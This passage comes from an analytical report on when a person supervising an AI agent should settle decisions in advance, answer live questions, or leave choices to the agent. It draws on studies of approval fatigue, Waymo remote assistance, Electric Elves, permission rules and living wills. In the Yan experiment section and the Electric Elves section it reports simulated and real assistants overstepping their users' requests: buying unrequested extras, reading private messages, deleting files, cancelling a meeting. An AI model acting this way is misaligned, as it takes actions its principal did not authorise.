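Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. But about 83% of testers approved the command early in a session, before they had much reason to be fatigued, and sending them fewer requests would not have prevented those approvals. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it decided when the command would appear, so the testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways, such as clicking faster throughout the session.

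People may be more careful outside the experiment, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product. In the same post, it reports that its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and announces that the check will replace most permission requests by default. In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, and users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

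Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said that how closely they examined an agent's actions depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how much time they had. These self-reports can't show how many bad requests people missed. But time pressure is a particular problem for the organiser, who has very little time on stage.

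For a request that she can approve or refuse, *E* is the chance that she ought to refuse, times the chance that she approves anyway, times the loss if she does. Suppose she ought to refuse one request in twenty, and wrongly approving it loses 8 points, perhaps because a talk goes online after its speaker asked to keep it off. If she misses 83% of the bad requests, as the testers did early on, *E* is 0.05 × 0.83 × 8, or about 0.33 points. If she misses 95%, as they did after 50 requests, *E* is 0.38 points. With these numbers, fatigue adds only 0.05 points, and most of the loss comes from her not checking closely even before she tires.

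In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' only possible mistake was to say yes too readily. A question like "Shall I cut him off or let him finish?" can't be answered with a simple yes. The agent may get a more careful reply by naming both options and what each would lead to, though the experiment didn't test this.

### One cause, many questions

In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent's chance of finding its answer in the records is independent of whether the others find theirs. During a real event, though, a single failure can leave many agents needing help at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

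Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's transport regulator. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. A car waits for an answer once it has asked, so some stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

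Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total doesn't measure how often a late answer held up a car. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to come and move the car, which the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says happened at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Much of *D* here fell on people who had nothing to do with the question.

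Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that a signal between car and helper typically takes a quarter of a second or less to travel one way, so the connection was not the bottleneck. In February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be plenty if cars need help at different times, but far too few if hundreds ask in the same hour. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much spare capacity Waymo normally has. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven driverless-car companies would tell a US senator how often their remote assistants step in.

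Waymo introduced these confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. Each request was reasonable by itself, since a short wait is better than a crash, but the wait is short only if few other cars are sending requests.

The organiser could run into the same problem if the venue's wifi fails during a session. The stream stops, the ticket scanner goes offline, the live captions freeze and a remote speaker can't join. If the agent sends a separate question about each, and the organiser answers at most one per five-minute period with *a* = 0.25, the fourth answer comes after 4/*a* = 16 periods on average, or 80 minutes, when the session is already over. The agent would do better to ask one question about the cause, such as whether to pay £200 for the backup line and run everything through it, and it would get an answer in 20 minutes on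 average.

Waymo has made a similar change and can now mark a whole area as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also alerts staff, so they can respond before a long queue builds up.

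## Choosing which decisions to settle in advance

Writing an instruction takes the organiser effort once, but a live question takes effort every time the agent asks it. So she needs to consider how often a decision will come up as well as how important it is. A short calculation lets her compare the options for each decision on her list.

### The break-even formula

Suppose the organiser expects a fork to come up *n* times during the conference. She needs up to four more estimates:

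- *s* is the effort of settling the fork at setup, including thinking it through and writing the instruction.
- *d* is the loss each time the agent follows the instruction, compared with an instant and well-considered answer on the day.
- *k* is the cost of each live question, from waiting, interruption and careless answers.
- *g* is the loss each time the agent uses its own discretion.

She can measure all of these in minutes of her own time. If a loss falls on someone else, such as the online audience, she asks herself how many minutes she would work to prevent it.

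Over the whole day, settling the fork costs *s* + *nd*, asking costs *nk* and discretion costs *ng*. Settling beats asking when *s* + *nd* is less than *nk*, which rearranges to

*n* > *s* / (*k* − *d*), provided *k* is larger than *d*.

If *d* is at least as large as *k*, the instruction loses at least as much as a question every time, so writing it is never worth the effort. By the same steps, settling is better than discretion when *n* > *s* / (*g* − *d*), provided *g* is larger than *d*. The choice between asking and discretion doesn't depend on *n*, only on whether *k* or *g* is smaller. The easiest approach is to make that choice first and then check whether an instruction would be better still.

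The number *n* is an average, so it can be less than one. For example, a fork with a one-in-five chance of coming up once has *n* = 0.2.

### Four forks from the conference

Here are the organiser's estimates for four forks, in minutes. She has estimated *g* only for the room swap, at 0.5.

| Fork | *n* | *s* | *k* | *d* | Settle | Ask | Leave to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker overruns | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | **8** | 24 | – |
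| A sponsor wants to make an unscheduled announcement | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 9.5 | **2** | – |
| The stream fails while she can't answer | 0.2 | 10 | 90 | 5 | **11** | 18 | – |
| Two small workshops need to swap rooms | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 16 | **2** |

Last year, six of the eight sessions overran. Five minutes at setup would spare her six questions during the event, so she writes an instruction for overruns. The agent will sometimes cut off a talk that she would have let run, but the average loss is only half a minute.

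A sponsor might ask to make an announcement at half of conferences. To settle this in advance, the organizer would have to specify how long the announcement may be, what it may contain and when it may happen, and she would still have to guess how late the day will be running. She is better off waiting to see whether a sponsor asks.

The stream will probably not fail while she is on stage. If it does, 500 people may look at a black screen until she can reply, which is why *k* is 90. Deciding in advance how to handle a stream failure takes twice as long as deciding how to handle overruns and will probably prove unnecessary, but it is still the option with the lowest expected loss.

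Room swaps are common, but the agent knows the size of each room and group, and a poor swap is easy to fix. An instruction would do slightly better than the agent's own judgment, but it would take five minutes of work and save only 1.2 minutes over four swaps.

For the other three decisions, the organiser can work out how good the agent's judgement would have to be for her to rely on it. The agent's discretion would be better than the instruction on overruns if *g* were below 1.3 minutes, and better than the instruction on the stream if *g* were below 55. For the sponsor's announcement, it would be better than asking her if *g* were below 4. She may well trust the agent that far with a sponsor, and if so, she should leave that decision to it too.

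### What an instruction leaves out

The loss *d* arises because the organiser learns some facts only during the event. If the instruction ignores a fact that would have changed her decision, *d* is the value of knowing that fact. In the lunch example, knowing the caterer's answer was worth 1.5 points.

A simple estimate of *d* is the chance that the instruction picks the wrong action, multiplied by the average loss when it does. If one overrunning talk in ten deserves more time, and cutting it off loses the equivalent of 5 minutes, *d* is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the organiser's advance answer to the sponsor would be wrong three times in ten, and each wrong answer loses the equivalent of 10 minutes, *d* is 3. For a question such as who may watch the recordings, *d* may be close to zero.

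She can reduce *d* by adding a condition to the instruction, but this raises *s*. Suppose she spends two more minutes describing when a speaker may have extra time, and *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Over six overruns she saves 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 minutes, which is less than the time she spent. The condition would be worth adding if there were twelve overruns, since it would then save 2.4 minutes.

### How wrong the estimates can be

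These numbers are guesses, so this table shows how far each could move, with the others held fixed, before the organiser should choose differently. The last column refers to discretion for the room swap and to a live question for the other forks.

| Fork and current choice | Change if *n* is | Change if *s* is | Change if each question or use of discretion costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun: settle | below 1.4 (now 6) | above 21 (now 5) | below 1.3 (now 4) |
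| Sponsor: ask | above 8 (now 0.5) | below 0.5 (now 8) | above 19 (now 4) |
| Stream: settle | below 0.12 (now 0.2) | above 17 (now 10) | below 55 (now 90) |
| Room swap: leave to the agent | above 16.7 (now 4) | below 1.2 (now 5) | above 1.45 (now 0.5) |

The organiser's choices about overruns and the sponsor would change only if her estimates were badly wrong. A smaller error could change her choice about the stream. If the chance of failure is one in ten instead of one in five, asking takes 9 minutes on average and settling the decision in advance takes 10.5. The instruction would then waste only 1.5 minutes on average, because the two totals are always similar near the break-even point.

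Underestimating *n* would waste much more time than overestimating it. If *n* is really 0.4, settling the decision in advance takes 12 minutes and asking takes 36. An organiser who can't decide whether *n* is 0.1 or 0.4 should therefore write the instruction.

If she is short of time at setup, she should start with the decisions that save the most time per minute of work. The overrun instruction takes 5 minutes to write and saves 16, while the stream instruction takes 10 and saves 7.

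The formula slightly undervalues instructions because it treats *k* as fixed, even though removing one question also shortens the wait for any others. It also covers only the forks that the organiser has listed, since she has no *n* for a case she hasn't thought of.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the agent can reverse a mistake, the organiser loses at most the effort of fixing it. An irreversible mistake raises both *d* and *g* because the organiser bears the full loss.

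The room swap shows the effect. Suppose the agent makes a poor swap one time in ten when it uses its own judgement and one time in twenty-five when it follows an instruction. If a poor swap costs 5 minutes to reverse, *g* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, as before. Now suppose the venue gives the vacated room to another group, so the workshops can't swap back. These are the totals for four swaps if everything else stays the same:

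| Loss from a poor swap | Settle | Ask | Leave to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (easy to reverse) | 5.8 | 16 | **2** |
| 40 minutes (a crowded workshop) | **11.4** | 16 | 16 |
| 200 minutes (a cancelled workshop) | 37 | **16** | 80 |

An instruction is better than discretion once the loss exceeds about 21 minutes, and a live question is better than an instruction once it exceeds about 69 minutes. Irreversibility is therefore a reason not to leave a decision to the agent's discretion, though asking about it during the event is sometimes better than settling it in advance.

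The table assumes the organiser never gives a wrong answer to a live question. If her answers were wrong one time in a hundred, a 200-minute loss would add 2 minutes to *k* and bring the total for asking to 24, which is still the lowest. If they were wrong more than about 3% of the time, the instruction would be better. If a serious decision would reach her only when she is busy, she may do better to settle it beforehand at her desk, even with less information.

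Sometimes the agent can avoid asking a question during the event by choosing a reversible step. For example, it can upload the recordings privately and ask about publishing them later.

### Rules, standards and contract clauses

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines a similar trade-off in law. It compares rules, which spell out what the law requires, with standards, which leave the details to a court. Rules usually take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use, because people have to work out what they mean before acting and courts have to do so afterwards. The more often a law applies, the easier it is to justify the one-off effort of writing a rule. In the organiser's formula, that effort corresponds to *s* and the number of times the law applies to *n*.

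Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses water pollution to illustrate the difference between rules and standards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, which substances count. A company governed by the standard has to predict the court's decision. Similarly, an agent using discretion has to predict what the organiser would want, and hears from her only afterwards. If the agent asks a live question instead, it gets the answer before it acts.

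Kaplow argues that standards are not always more sensitive to circumstances than rules, as many commentators assume they are. A court applying a standard can consider anything relevant, but considering all of it would take almost unlimited effort. A tax code, for example, makes far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked how much a person should pay. The organiser faces the same limit on stage, where she may consider less in ten seconds than she did at setup. Deciding later helps only if she has both the new facts and enough time to use them.

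Economists have applied similar reasoning to contracts. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) assume that describing circumstances and behaviour takes effort, which the parties may save by leaving a contract incomplete in two ways. A contract has *rigidity* if what it requires doesn't depend enough on circumstances, and *discretion* if it doesn't specify behaviour in enough detail. For the organiser, the harm from rigidity comes through *d* and the harm from discretion through *g*.

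*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) illustrates the effort of writing a precise rule with an airport guard who should search a bag only if it is red. "Search every bag" is shorter to write, but rigid, and it wastes time on blue bags. If the contract doesn't mention bags, the guard has discretion. In the model, the guard always prefers the opposite of what the employer wants, so discretion does more harm than it would with an agent that is trying to help.

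Battigalli and Maggi's 2008 model also lets the parties write a new clause in each period, after seeing what has happened. They can write "search red bags" once, or keep updating a simpler clause as different bags arrive. A single conditional clause is best if describing the circumstances takes little effort compared with describing the action repeatedly, while updating is best if describing the circumstances takes a lot of effort. In between, it can be best to start with a simple clause and replace it with a conditional one later. Battigalli and Maggi cite a study by Meihuizen and Wiggins, who found that many gas supply contracts in the United States gained conditions over time.

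In this model, a longer relationship favours the conditional clause because the parties use it more often. A more stable environment favours updating because they can keep the old clause until something changes. The organiser should therefore be careful about counting repeated questions separately in *n*. If six speakers ask whether they may use the side door, and the answer is yes all day, she needs to answer only once and tell the agent to give the others the same answer.

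The parties in the model can always write a new clause once they know the situation, as if the organiser were free to answer every question. Battigalli and Maggi chose this assumption to make the test harder for conditional clauses, and note that such clauses would be best more often if the parties had to write them before seeing what happened. An organiser who is on stage for most of the day often can't answer questions, so she has more reason than the parties in the model to write conditions in advance.

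### When nobody knows how often a fork will come up

The organiser may have no idea what *n* is. At a new venue, for example, she can't tell whether one or twenty people without tickets will ask for a free seat. Settling the question in advance wastes her effort if nobody asks, but if she leaves it open and twenty people ask, she gets twenty interruptions.

Computer scientists call this the rent-or-buy problem, or the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski can rent skis each day or buy a pair. A good rule is to rent until the total rent would reach the purchase price, and then buy.

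For the organiser, the "rent" is the extra loss, *k* − *d*, each time someone asks instead of following an instruction. She should answer questions until the next one would bring the total extra loss to *s*, and then write the instruction. Suppose *s* is 6 minutes and *k* − *d* is 2. She answers the first two questions, for an extra loss of 4 minutes, and writes the instruction when the third person arrives. Her total is 10 minutes, not counting the loss *d*, which she bears each time either way. If she had known that at least three people would come, she would have written the instruction at the start, which takes 6 minutes.

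She could choose a different moment to write it. For each choice, this table shows the number of visitors that makes her regret it most:

| She writes the instruction at | Visitors in the worst case | Her cost | Best possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first visitor | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| The second | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| The third | 3 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| The fourth | 4 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
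| The fifth | 5 | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |

With this rule, her total cost is always less than twice the best possible cost. To prove it, write *c* for *k* − *d*, and let *m* be the first occurrence at which the total extra cost of asking would reach *s*, so that *mc* is at least *s* but (*m* − 1)*c* is less than *s*.

If the fork comes up fewer than *m* times, she asks every time. This gives the lowest possible total in hindsight, because the total stays below *s*. If the fork comes up *m* times or more, settling it at the start would have been best, with a total of *s*. Her total is instead (*m* − 1)*c* + *s*, which is less than 2*s* because (*m* − 1)*c* is less than *s*. Adding the unavoidable *nd* to both totals brings their ratio closer to one.

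This guarantee is for someone who knows nothing about *n*. If last year's records suggest six overruns, she should write the instruction at setup, because waiting would only mean answering the first few questions as well.

The proof also assumes that writing the instruction takes the same effort at any time. During the event, it may take longer or distract her from something more important. If it takes 12 minutes instead of 6, under the same rule she answers five questions and writes the instruction at the sixth, which takes 22 minutes in total, compared with 6 if she had written it at setup. The agent can reduce this effort by drafting the instruction from her earlier answers. After she has let two people in, it could ask, "Shall I let in anyone else without a ticket while there are free seats?"

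The rule doesn't help with a fork like the stream failure. Leaving one question unanswered there is far worse than having to write the instruction, so under the rule she would write it the first time the stream fails. But the agent can't reach her then, so she has to decide at setup whether to write an instruction for such a fork, even if her estimate of *n* is poor.

### Asking with a deadline

The organiser can also combine a question with an instruction. At 12:25, the agent could write, "May he finish? I'll stop him at 12:30 unless you say yes." The agent uses her answer if she replies in time and follows the default otherwise. She still has to choose the default at setup, but it can cause a loss only when she doesn't reply.

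Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) analysed this option in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, after building a system of software assistants called Electric Elves. Ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used it from June to December 2000. Each person's assistant could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch, with or without asking the user first. In the paper's notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then decides for itself.

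Their formula for the expected value of such a plan has two parts. Let *T* be the deadline, *p*(*t*) the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *P*(*T*) the chance of a reply by the deadline. *H*(*t*) is the expected quality of the human's decision, *A*(*T*) that of the agent's, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having waited until *t*. The expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*H*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *P*(*T*)] × [*A*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)].

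The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the rest covers the case where the agent has to decide. The agent should stop waiting once the expected loss from further delay exceeds the benefit of having the human decide.

A deadline for a reply isn't always useful. If each minute of waiting does the same harm, and the chance of a reply never changes, the agent is in the same position after ten minutes as it was at the start. If it was right to ask, it is right to keep waiting. A deadline helps when delay becomes more harmful over time, as when lunch is about to go cold, or when a reply becomes less likely.

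Suppose the leader of an afternoon workshop hasn't arrived. The agent asks the organiser, who is on stage, whether to merge the group with another one. As before, she has a 25% chance of replying in each five-minute period. The first period of waiting counts as a loss of 1 minute on her scale, the second as 2, the third as 3, and so on, as the group gets restless. If she doesn't reply by the deadline, the agent merges the groups. The table gives the expected loss when that default is 6 minutes worse than her own answer and when it is 18 minutes worse.

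| Deadline | Default worse by 6 | Default worse by 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 5 minutes | **5.5** | 14.5 |
| 10 minutes | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| 15 minutes | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| 20 minutes | 7.8 | **11.6** |
| 25 minutes | 8.9 | 11.7 |

The best deadline is five minutes if the default is reasonable and twenty if it is poor. An agent that always used five minutes would lose about three minutes when the default is poor.

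In an early version of Electric Elves, an assistant that had asked its user a question would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then gave every question a five-minute limit. This worked better overall, but after one time-out an assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another assistant volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

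Users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks but about an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply stays constant over time, as Scerri and colleagues assume, about 63% of questions to someone at a desk would get an answer within five minutes, but only 8% of questions to someone elsewhere. When the user was out of the office, the five-minute time-out therefore left almost every decision to the assistant. In the researchers' model, a fixed five-minute time-out works well when the assistant decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decisions are ten times better.

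The agent can sometimes delay a decision while it waits for an answer. An Electric Elves assistant could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, and the organiser's agent could give the workshop group an exercise to start on. Scerri and colleagues found that delaying helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If it is very low, the extra time probably won't bring an answer, and if it is very high, the answer will probably come soon anyway. Repeated delays also annoy people. One early assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, so the researchers later limited delays to three.

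The later version chose its approach for each decision by weighing the user's location, the importance of the meeting and the inconvenience of delay. Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes without the user. These figures don't measure how often the assistants were right. Scerri and colleagues say the later version consistently made sensible decisions, but they had built the system and were among its users.

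Users could also set limits in advance. Some forbade their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some required them to ask in situations where they might otherwise have acted alone. For example, a user who always answers when she is in her office could require the assistant to ask her when she is there, because it would rarely have to wait long for a reply.

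## Whether people decide well at the setup stage

The loss from following an instruction, *d* in the break-even formula, depends on how well the organiser decides during setup. She has an evening to decide instead of ten seconds, and nobody is waiting for her. But she has fewer facts than she will have on the day, and she has to imagine the case she is judging. If she assumes that a speaker who overruns will be boring, she may write a rule that cuts off the best talk of the conference. A bad rule would also affect all six speakers who overrun, while a bad decision during the event would affect only one.

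### An experiment with standing rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people use this kind of rule. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated AI assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the person's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

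One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model reviewed the actions first. It let 8 run and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 overreach actions. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

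| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Live questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

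The rules reduced the number of live questions, but they saved only about 13 seconds once setup is included. The confidence interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow with more actions per day, as the break-even formula would predict.

### Why the rules gave so little protection

Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. This is what happened to the group's 245 overreach actions:

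| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people approved 133 when the assistant asked, and a rule allowed the other 15. The result therefore mainly shows that people failed to commit to rules in advance. It is much weaker evidence of how well rules work once people commit to them.

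The rules that did settle a decision blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, or 67%. People who approved every action blocked slightly fewer, 60%, but people who write "Never" may be more cautious to begin with. The rules also blocked 11 required actions, out of the 28 that Yan's counts imply they covered. For example, "never spend money" stops the agent from buying an unneeded lounge pass, but also from booking a necessary ride to the airport.

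Private information is the clearest case, because both of the private-data actions were overreach and "Never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Ten people chose "Never", two chose "Do it automatically" and 23 chose "Ask me first". Those 23 approved 32 of the 46 requests they received. If all 35 had chosen "Never" and otherwise acted the same, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%. But they could not have known during setup that the assistant would never need their private data, so wanting to see each request was reasonable.

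The failure to commit doesn't explain why the rule-writers approved so many requests. In principle, "Ask me first" put them in the same position as people who were asked about every action, but they approved 67% of overreach requests, compared with 40% in that group. Their approval rate was also the highest of the three groups for each of the seven actions. Approval fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they had fewer requests to answer. The rules also didn't just filter out requests that people would have refused, because 60% of all overreach actions ran in this group, whichever rule covered them, compared with 40% in the group that was asked every time. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't show whether that is right, though people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

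An overreach request can also be for something the person wants. At least 84% of people in every group approved a call to the airport that nobody had requested, and some may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. Before the day began, participants had said how an assistant should handle similar actions. In the group with rules, 56 overreach requests were for something the person had said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, while others may have given in. The experiment can't show which of their two answers was better.

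The study has other limitations. It is a single-author preprint, the session took about 11 minutes, and nothing real was at stake. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited 19 more for the rules group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the 94 people from the randomised stage, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved every action was 25.0 points, so the result does not depend on the later recruits. But only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

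### Rejecting plans and rejecting requests

Anthropic's figures for its coding assistant seem more encouraging about advance decisions. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. A plan is a little like a sheet of standing instructions, because the user judges several actions before any of them happens. Anthropic interprets the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that users examine them more closely, which is plausible because users usually see a plan before the work starts, while permission requests interrupt it.

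However, a plan also contains more to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, the same as for a single request, they would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without reading any step more carefully. Users may also reject a good plan because they have thought of something they want more. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users accepted, and both figures would be needed to show better judgement.

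The same post shows that many developers do set rules in advance, but the rules are far too broad. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude run shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as permissive, such as allowing any Python program.

Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any requests from the assistant, whereas many of these developers had probably clicked through hundreds of requests. The organiser could make the same mistake if she follows the rent-or-buy rule and writes an instruction only after answering several questions, because by then she may be annoyed enough to write "do whatever you think best". She can avoid this by having the agent draft an instruction that covers only the kind of request she has already approved.

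### What living wills show about deciding beforehand

Medicine has the longest history of research on advance decisions. A living will is a document in which a person states which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills have failed as a policy, and they find problems at every step needed for one to work. People have to write it, know what they will want and state it clearly. The document then has to reach whoever is making the decision, and that person has to understand and follow it.

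People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one study, 201 elderly people considered the same treatment described in three ways. The share who wanted it was 12% with a negative description, 18% with wording from a real advance directive, and 30% with a positive description. Over three-quarters changed their minds at least once. The organiser might likewise answer "Should I interrupt an invited speaker?" differently from "Should I make 200 people wait for lunch?", though both questions are about the same choice.

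Preferences also change with time and circumstances. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a pooled analysis of eleven studies, in which 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same. They also describe a study of 18 women in a natural childbirth class, whose preferences shifted towards avoiding pain when active labour began. After the birth, their preferences shifted again, towards avoiding anaesthesia for the next child. By then the women had experienced labour, so inexperience can't explain the second shift. People don't always stand by the answer they give during an event, which may be as temporary as one given beforehand.

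Even a clear document may add little for someone who already knows the person who wrote it. Relatives who were asked to predict which treatments a patient would choose were right about 70% of the time. In a randomised trial, relatives who could read the patient's living will predicted no better than those who couldn't, even if they had just discussed it with the patient. Emergency doctors who had never met the patient did predict better with the document. An agent that has worked with the organiser for years may therefore learn little from her instructions, while a new agent could learn a lot.

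Fagerlin and Schneider argued against urging living wills on everyone, but they could imagine recommending one to a patient whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is imminent and whose preferences are specific and strong. An organiser who has run the conference before and is planning next week's is closer to that patient than to a healthy person imagining an unknown illness years ahead.

### How stable preferences are

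*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews found preferences more stable, but Murali and colleagues point out that those reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

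Among the 15 studies that the review rated as good, the share of patients who changed their answer was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment. Part of this increase comes from the definition, which counts any change at any point. If patients have a 20% chance of giving a new answer each time they are asked again, a study that asks twice will find that 20% of them changed, and a study that asks five times will find that 59% did (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). A patient who changes their answer and later returns to the first one also counts as having changed. The organiser therefore can't use these figures to estimate how likely an instruction is to be wrong when the agent needs it.

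The reasons preferences change matter more to the organiser. Murali and colleagues found that patients' preferences changed with their health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. The organiser's preferences about lunch breaks probably won't change much in a week, but she could be more anxious on the day, or learn that the stream has ten times the audience she expected. Instructions that depend on how anxious she is or how large the audience is are the most likely to be out of date.

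### Stating aims and granting leeway

Some doctors responded to these problems by changing what patients decide in advance. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, argue that planning should prepare people to make good decisions when the time comes. In their example, a patient with lung cancer has refused mechanical ventilation but then has sudden heart failure, which a short time on a ventilator might treat successfully. The refusal then needs to be reconsidered, and following it automatically could be what this report calls a misfire.

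They propose that the patient choose someone to decide for them, and tell that person what matters most to them and how much leeway the person has. Doctors can ask the patient, for example, whether family and doctors may depart from what the patient said if they think something else would be better for the patient, and whether there are any decisions that nobody may ever change. The organiser can answer the same questions for her agent. She might let it depart from the timetable if the venue's engineer advises it, but never let it publish a recording against a speaker's wishes.

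Fagerlin and Schneider also prefer appointing a decision-maker, partly because that person will know more at the time than the patient could have known in advance. Sudore and Fried say that people find it harder to decide for a relative without any idea of what the relative would have wanted, so leeway works best alongside a statement of aims. But they report that broad statements, such as wanting to keep one's dignity, are often too general to settle a particular decision. They leave the question of whether their approach improves decisions to later research.

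The evidence is mixed on whether people's aims are more stable than their specific choices. Murali and colleagues found no difference between the two. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important six aims were to them. At least 80% gave stable answers about five of the aims, such as being comfortable or staying independent, but only 61% did so about extending life.

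The five stable aims were also the ones that most people called important, and hardly anyone objects to comfort. Extending life divided people, perhaps because it can conflict with the other aims, and it was the least stable. For the organiser, "keep everyone happy" would be a very stable aim, but the agent couldn't use it to make a decision at 12:25. It could use a priority such as "the audience in the hall comes before the audience online", which settles which aim gives way. The organiser should think hardest about these priorities and review them shortly before the event.

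### Helping the organiser commit

Yan's participants had to set one rule for each category of action, such as "spend money" or "delete something", but many wanted different answers in different cases. Before writing their rules, they had judged two concrete examples from each category, such as paying a small fee to finish a task they had requested and buying an optional extra they had not requested. In 66 of the 140 pairs, the same person answered the two examples differently, and in 53 of those 66 the person then chose "Ask me first" as the rule.

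People were more decisive about the examples than about the categories. Yan's figures imply that at least 110 of the 280 answers to the examples, or 39%, were "Do it automatically" or "Never", compared with 19% of the rules. Questionnaire answers don't commit anyone to anything, so concrete cases may help less in practice. Still, the organiser will probably find it easier to decide about specific purchases, such as an adapter for a speaker who is due on stage, a taxi for one who has missed a train or flowers for a sponsor, than about "purchases" in general.

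Concrete examples won't be enough to get everyone to settle a rule in advance. In 22 of the pairs, the person gave the same decisive answer to both examples. They then chose the matching rule in only 11 of these pairs, and "Ask me first" in 10. The people who chose "Ask me first" in these pairs seem to have had a clear view but wanted to be able to decide differently later.

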